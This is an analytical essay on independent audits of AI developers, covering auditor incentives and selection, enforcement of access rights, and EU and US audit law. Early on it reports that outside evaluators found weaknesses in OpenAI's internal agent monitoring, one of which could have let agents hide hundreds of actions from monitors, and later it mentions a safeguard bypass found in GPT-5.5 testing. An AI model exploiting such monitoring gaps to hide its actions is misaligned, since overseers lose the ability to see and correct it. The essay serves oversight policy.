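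Scarcity should give a respected auditor some bargaining power, especially once a developer has publicly promised to let outsiders in. METR's experience fits this. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and they could not independently disclose the redactions.

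In October Anthropic gave METR much better terms, including the right to question redactions publicly. Between the two agreements, Amodei and Altman both promised embedded evaluators, and evaluators issued their public letter. The agreements involve different companies, so comparing them proves little, but the promises probably made it more awkward to refuse METR.

A shortage of auditors helps an auditor less once the audit starts, because the developer still controls the evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

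**Tiered access and new auditors.** Anthropic's tiers favour the developer most at the lowest level, where an auditor still has to earn the right to publish freely. The prospect of promotion has the same effect as raising the value of future work from 20 to 40 in the repeat-business example, which was enough to make the auditor search less thoroughly. But tiers also let in new auditors that no developer would trust with everything at once, and a larger number of capable auditors would eventually make the market less dependent on METR. Anthropic could keep that benefit and weaken the incentive to search less thoroughly by publishing the conditions for promotion, such as two completed reviews without a leak, and promoting any auditor that met them.

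The companies discussed barring auditors from working inside two developers at once, to protect trade secrets. Such a bar makes each auditor scarcer, which helps it negotiate its contract. After signing, however, the auditor has no other embedded client to fall back on if the developer becomes difficult. It also cannot compare two companies' practices at first hand, and a developer could keep the best auditor away from its rivals by hiring it first.

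Barring individuals from working with more than one developer is much less harmful than barring whole organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it is not under an organisation-wide ban. But even a bar on individuals favours larger auditors, because an organisation with thirty people can assign separate teams to two developers, while one with three probably cannot.

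**Commercial ties.** Anthropic requires its evaluators to be competent and independent, which means, for example, that they may not hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A broad reading of the funding condition would rule out a fee for the audit, which a commercial firm such as Faculty would normally need. Faculty's parent, Accenture, has clients that want help adopting AI, so it could also want to stay on good terms with AI companies. If a developer can move consulting work elsewhere along with the audit, it can threaten an auditor with the loss of more than one contract.

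Goodfire's role at OpenAI, which resembles contract work, raises a similar question, since a company that sells a useful service has good reason to please the customer. Commercial interests can also give an auditor reason to be harsh. Hugging Face distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's, so a damaging finding might benefit it. Disclosing such interests would let readers take them into account, though it would not remove the incentive.

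### Assigning auditors and pooling their fees

The Gujarat trial suggests that developers should not choose their own auditors. A public institute or an independent body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each audit. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, propose a similar system that appoints firms from a pool according to their expertise. An auditor could then report a serious flaw without losing its chance of the next assignment, which would reduce *d* to nearly zero in the repeat-business example.

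Assigning auditors is harder in AI because there are so few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas perhaps two or three organisations can examine a model's internal computations for signs of deception. The assigning body could send a team that lacks the right skills or that the developer does not trust with its secrets. Frequent reassignment would also waste the months an auditor spends learning one company's systems. A compromise would be to assign an auditor for two years and let the developer reject one name from a shortlist for a stated reason.

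Pooling the fees would cut the financial link between developers and auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and the fund would pay the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of industry fees and public money. In Gujarat the fund paid nearly twice the usual price, which did not cover an honest audit. If developers controlled the fund, they could keep audits small by limiting its budget. Auditors would also still depend on the developer for access.

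A government could avoid choosing among private auditors by doing the work itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine American audit systems, in fields such as aviation and finance, and found that public bodies are more involved when the information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, and failures could harm outsiders. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need white-box access, and leave most other audits to supervised private firms. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The study describes who audits each field but does not measure which systems work best.

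### Common minimum terms

Auditors could also agree to refuse weak terms. Suppose two auditors each decide whether to insist on strong publication rights. If both insist, they share the work and each gets 5. If only one gives way, it gets all the work, which is worth only 6 on weak terms, and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gets 3. Each auditor does better by giving way whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 instead of 5. Keeping to a shared agreement would make both better off and give the public stronger audits.

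The evaluators' letter of September 2026 was a step towards such a commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, had already proposed minimum conditions in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for the same purpose, to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

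The strength of a minimum depends on how many auditors hold to it. In the example, a third auditor that has not signed could take all the work at 6. The letter does not prevent this, because a researcher's signature does not oblige their employer to turn down a contract. A strict minimum would also keep newcomers out of Anthropic's first tier. The minimum could allow one trial audit under weaker terms if the auditor discloses this in its report.

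Giving all auditors the same contract terms would not stop developers from looking for a lenient one. Two auditors with identical access and publication rights can still disagree about whether the same evidence is alarming, and the developer can hire the one who is less concerned.

### Accreditation and repeat checks

An accrediting body could screen out auditors that lack the skill or independence to make such judgments. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that has overseen the accountants of public companies since 2002.

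Credit ratings show how accreditation can limit competition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives certain agencies an official status that many investors require. By 2008 ten agencies had it, but three of them held more than 90% of the market, and one of the commission's members blamed the commission's approach for limiting competition. An AI accreditation scheme that required years of experience would probably favour METR and a few others, making it harder for a developer to shop around but also harder to replace a complacent auditor.

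A certificate is also weak evidence of how hard an auditor works on a particular day. The auditors in Gujarat who invented their readings all had certificates, which is why the trial paid engineering colleges to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In an AI audit, a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests and reread a sample of the transcripts, and an auditor's pay or accreditation could depend on how well the two sets of results matched. The second team would need much the same access as the first, so the developer would have to trust another group of outsiders with its secrets.

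## Enforcing a right of access

A second audit team does not help if the developer refuses to show the evidence to either team. Refusing may breach the access agreement, but the auditor still needs a way to enforce it, or at least to make a breach expensive.

Suppose an audit agreement entitles the auditor to any record that the developer's own risk team uses. Three weeks into a six-week audit, the auditor asks for a group of AI agents' June logs, which the risk team has already read, and the developer refuses. The auditor could turn to a court, the developer's board, the public or, in some places, a government.

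### Going to court

Courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been kept. The auditor in the example has lost very little money. It may have lost a few days of staff time, and an auditor that takes no fee, like Transluce at OpenAI, cannot claim a lost payment. The main losers are the customers and members of the public who would have learned what the logs showed, and they usually cannot sue over a contract they did not sign.

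The contract could require the developer to pay a fixed sum, such as $10 million, for each unjustified refusal of access. American and English courts enforce such clauses if the sum is reasonable relative to the harm or to the interest the clause protects, but they tend to strike down clauses that look like a punishment. They might therefore not enforce a sum large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

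The auditor could instead ask a court to order the developer to hand over the logs. This suits the auditor better because it wants the logs, not money. But judges prefer to award money where they can, and dislike supervising a working relationship. Lawsuits also take months, and the auditor has three weeks left. By the time the court rules, the developer may have replaced the model.

A private arbitrator could be much faster than a court. The agreement could name an arbitrator who has the right technical knowledge and is already cleared to see the developer's secrets. It could require the arbitrator to decide within five working days whether a refusal of access was for one of the agreed reasons.

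Finally, the auditor could end the contract. This threat works in most business disputes because the other side wants the work done, but a developer that has refused access may be glad if the auditor leaves. Confidentiality clauses also normally outlast the contract, so the auditor's departure harms the developer only if the contract lets the auditor say publicly why it left.

For some refusals, a replacement is a better remedy than a penalty, so the agreement could require a developer that withholds one kind of evidence to offer another within a week. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when such a substitution works by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying how much of a model's internals they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were.

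The most useful kind of access depended on the task. More queries and computing power helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer that had reported the model's answer to a different question. In detecting lies by four large language models, initial access to the internal layers helped a lot, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. These are narrow laboratory tasks, but they suggest that extra computing power is a poor replacement for access to a model's internals when the auditor is looking for tampering.

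### Going over the manager's head

The person who refuses an auditor access to logs may be a middle manager protecting a team, and someone more senior might overrule them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, the auditor would send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

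METR's public account of its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic mentions no formal procedure of this kind. The lack of one did not obviously harm the pilot, as Anthropic fixed one serious monitoring bug within a day of hearing about it. But without one, an auditor in a less friendly engagement would have nobody to appeal to.

A senior safety employee may have reasons to play down a problem, or may lack the authority to solve it. A board can order the company to open its files, although it relies on management for much of what it knows. Charnock and colleagues point out that it is hard to define when a concern is serious enough to escalate. Refused access can have a simpler rule, under which any refusal the two sides have not settled within three working days goes automatically to the board's committee. The auditor then doesn't have to decide whether to complain, which it may be reluctant to do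 if it hopes for more work from the company.

### The financial auditor's answer

Financial auditors have long had rules for clients that withhold evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 210, an auditor should accept an engagement only if management acknowledges its duty to provide all relevant information, anything further the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to staff. If management proposes a restriction so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must normally decline the engagement.

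International Standard on Auditing 705 covers restrictions that management imposes after the auditor has accepted the engagement. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction, tells the board if management refuses, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the evidence is still unavailable and the gap could affect only one part of the accounts, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fair apart from that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns where that is practical and legal, and otherwise issues a disclaimer, which states that it cannot give an opinion.

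An AI auditor could follow the same steps. If the June logs cover a few agents doing routine work, the auditor could report its conclusions with an exception for that group. If they cover the agents most likely to have misbehaved, it should say that it cannot reach a conclusion. Transluce can already do something similar, since it has the right to report what OpenAI declined to show it.

The accountants' method works partly because other people insist on a clean opinion. Listed companies have to file audited accounts, and lenders often demand them. Nobody yet requires an AI developer to produce a clean audit, so the consequences of a disclaimer depend on how readers respond. Brundage and colleagues want governments to put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially in health and defence. A developer that withheld logs could then lose a contract.

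### Promises that enforce themselves

Most businesses keep most of their promises without court enforcement, because they would lose future business by breaking one. Economists have a simple condition for when the prospect of that loss is enough. Applying it to access agreements is an inference, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a developer gains *B* in each period from a good relationship with its auditor, for example because customers trust it more. A benefit one period away is worth only a fraction *δ* of the same benefit now. If the developer refuses a request, it gains *G* once, and the auditor leaves for good. The developer then loses *δB* in the next period, *δ*²*B* in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to *δB*/(1 − *δ*), so the developer keeps its promise only if:

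*G* ≤ *δB*/(1 − *δ*)

With a *B* of 5 and a *δ* of 0.9, the limit is 45. The developer will hand over logs that would be worth 10 or 30 to hide, but not the record of a serious incident that would be worth 60 to hide. If the auditor can publish refusals, customers and investors may react as well. If this raises *B* to 8, the limit rises to 72 and the developer hands over the record.

| Situation | Most the developer loses by refusing | Does it hand over a record worth 60 to hide? |
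|---|---|---|
| Auditor leaves for good | 45 | No |
| Same, and refusals are public | 72 | Yes |
| Another auditor restores half of the benefit | 22.5 | No |
| Auditor comes back after two periods | About 8.6 | No |
| Developer cares less about the future (*δ* = 0.8) | 20 | No |

The fourth row may be the most realistic. An auditor that depends on access has good reasons to forgive a breach, and a developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear from committing one. The last row could describe a company in a close race with its rivals, or one that expects audits to become less common.

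A developer will keep a promise of this kind in ordinary weeks but break it when the evidence is most damaging. An auditor therefore learns little about how a developer will behave in a crisis from its answers to routine requests. Publicity adds pressure only if the audience cares, and a silent exit, like the one in METR's pilot, removes that pressure altogether.

### Making refusal a visible act

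A developer can often avoid refusing a request outright by leaving it unanswered or replying that the legal team is looking into it. The auditor then has no refusal to publish.

The agreement can prevent this by requiring access to be set up before the audit starts. The auditor's accounts would work on every system on the agreed list from the first day, and the permissions would renew automatically. To withhold the June logs, an employee would have to revoke a permission, and the computer system would record this and notify the auditor and the board's committee. Requests for anything else would count as refused after five working days without an answer.

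Charnock and colleagues also want procedures for cutting off access quickly in case an auditor's account is compromised. The two aims are compatible if the developer may revoke access at once but has to give a reason within a day. Setting up access early also helps after an incident, when nobody has time to negotiate, because the auditor would already know the systems and have a contract that covers them.

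A developer could still move sensitive work to a new system that the auditor's permissions do not cover, unless the agreement ties those permissions to those of an employee, as GovAI's default rule does.

### Legal powers in the European Union

A law can make refusing access expensive even for a developer that does not care about its relationship with the auditor. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

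Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can demand access through a software interface or by other means, including source code. Each demand must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

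The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. Access may extend to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. In urgent cases, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

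The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR or Apollo, which have agreements with developers.

These powers belong to the Commission, so an auditor that a developer has hired or invited cannot use them to get the June logs. At most, the Commission might ask for the logs itself, probably under its separate power to demand documents.

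Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group of requests covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients. If the answers are insufficient, it can then evaluate the models.

It is unclear how often the Commission will go that far. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). President Trump had threatened the EU with consequences for fining American companies under another law.

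A large fine can deter a developer even if it is unlikely to be imposed. Suppose each point in the repeated-dealing example is worth $1 million. Hiding the incident is then worth $60 million to the developer and losing the relationship costs it $45 million, so the expected fine has to be at least $15 million. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, and a 2.5% chance of that fine is enough.

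Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's Appendix 3.5, which deals with outside evaluators. Signatories must use these evaluators unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The access they owe evaluators can include the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

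The second exception could weaken an auditor's bargaining position. If every qualified auditor turns down a developer's terms because they are so poor, the developer might say that it tried and failed to find one. A regulator could prevent this by not counting an offer of inadequate access as a reasonable effort. According to Soares, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

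**Online platforms.** The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what a private auditor needs. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and not hamper or unduly influence its work. A supplementary regulation, 2024/436, sets out the details. If the auditor could not check something, its report must explain why. The company still chooses the auditor, but its duty to cooperate comes from the law, so the contract cannot remove it.

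### Legal duties in the United States

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. These developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the state's AI safety law, SB 315, and the company's internal controls.

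The law gives the auditor access to all necessary materials, provided the auditor follows the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor may be paid for the work but may have no other financial interest in the developer, and the payment cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

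Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a refused auditor cannot sue under it and would have to persuade the attorney general to act. State officials also have no explicit right to see the unredacted report, which the developer keeps for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft (2026). In the example, even if the developer were sure to be fined $1 million, the fine would close only a fifteenth of the gap. It might do more by drawing attention to the refusal.

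Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. California's definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and on what models do outside tests.

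DLA Piper lists the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two legislators, among the federal proposals for independent audits. The White House accord does not specify a method for evaluations, so refusing access would not breach any of its clauses.

| Rule | Who examines the company | Who chooses the examiner | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts, when it decides to | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
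| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The developer | None under the code itself |
| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms) | An independent auditor, every year | The platform | 6% of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | Not applicable | Not applicable |

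Government evaluators can also lack legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026 and found a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI did not have to wait for the institute to do so.

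### Resident inspectors

American banking has a much stronger version of embedded assessment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with assets over $500 billion, as Charnock and colleagues describe. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. For a year after examining a bank, senior examiners may not take paid work from it, so they have less reason to go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there.

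Other industries go further by having government inspectors on site. At least two federal inspectors work at each American nuclear plant. A slaughterhouse cannot legally produce meat for people unless a federal inspector is present, so it would have to stop work if it turned the inspector away. No current law has an equivalent rule for AI, but one might forbid a developer to start a large training run until its auditor's access was working.

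Bank examiners get the access they need, but their reports are mostly secret because the regulator can act on them itself. AI auditors have no such power, so they need to publish. Even with access, a regulator may not act in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

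### Protection from retaliation

If an auditor publishes a developer's refusal to grant access, the developer could sue the auditor, close its accounts or decline to renew its contract.

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against an auditor for good-faith work within the agreed scope. An auditor that accidentally opens a folder it was not supposed to see may keep quiet if it fears a claim for unauthorised access, in which case the developer never learns that its permissions are wrong. A safe harbour could protect an auditor that closes the folder and reports the mistake within a day, but not one that copies the contents.

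Researchers have asked for such protection for some time. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 called for both legal safe harbours and technical ones, which protect a researcher's account from suspension. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours to the state to increase transparency. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless auditors remain liable for harm they cause.

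A safe harbour does not oblige the developer to hire the auditor again, and losing future work is probably the more common worry. A contract can reduce this risk, for example by continuing access for six months after any critical report and requiring the developer to publish its reason if it then chooses not to renew. A determined developer could still drop the auditor, but the connection between the report and that decision would be easier to see.

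Employees who talk to auditors also need protection. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and employees can also call a state hotline. California protects whistleblowers too, while New York's act has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These rules cover reports to managers and officials, so it is less clear that they would protect an engineer who truthfully answered a private auditor's question. The access agreement could forbid the developer from punishing staff for such answers.

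Charnock and colleagues would extend whistleblower protection to individual evaluators, covering retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer. Otherwise, an audit body that wants to keep its access might silence an employee who has seen something alarming.

### Does legal force produce minimal compliance?

A developer that has to open its files may do only what the law requires. It could, for example, deliver 40,000 unsorted documents on the last permitted day and send a lawyer to every interview. Terms imposed from outside may also cause shading, although in the Clausthal experiment sellers shaded less when no participant had chosen the contract.

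Minimal compliance is also a problem in voluntary assurance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research on corporate environmental and social reporting in which many companies seemed to do the minimum that let them say they had obtained assurance. The paper also found that every established audit system it surveyed, from finance to health, gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Minimal compliance is therefore a reason to design legal access carefully, but weak evidence that auditors would do better without a legal right of access.

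Illinois may run into a version of the problem because its auditors check, in part, whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote and published. A developer that expects a strict audit has a reason to promise less or to make its promises vague. Regulators could limit this by setting minimum contents for the framework or by asking auditors to report when a developer weakens it.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) model the objection in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A company sells an AI system to a customer that would find it costly to switch. The company chooses how open to be and how much harm to prevent. It is only as open as the purchasing rules require, and it may prevent less harm than would be best for society.

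In the worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the company does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit right, the company lowers it to 0.37. Easier switching alone lowers it to 0.27, and adding a strong audit right lowers it to zero. By the same formulas, an audit right a fifth as strong would lower it to about 0.19, even with high switching costs.

Safety can therefore improve even when a company complies only minimally on paper. But in this model the audit right exposes the company to penalties whether or not it cooperates, while in practice an AI auditor depends on the developer for most of its evidence. The result fits best where the law secures evidence that is produced automatically, such as numbered logs and standing permissions. A law can also set a deadline for the June logs, but the auditor may still need a willing engineer to explain them.
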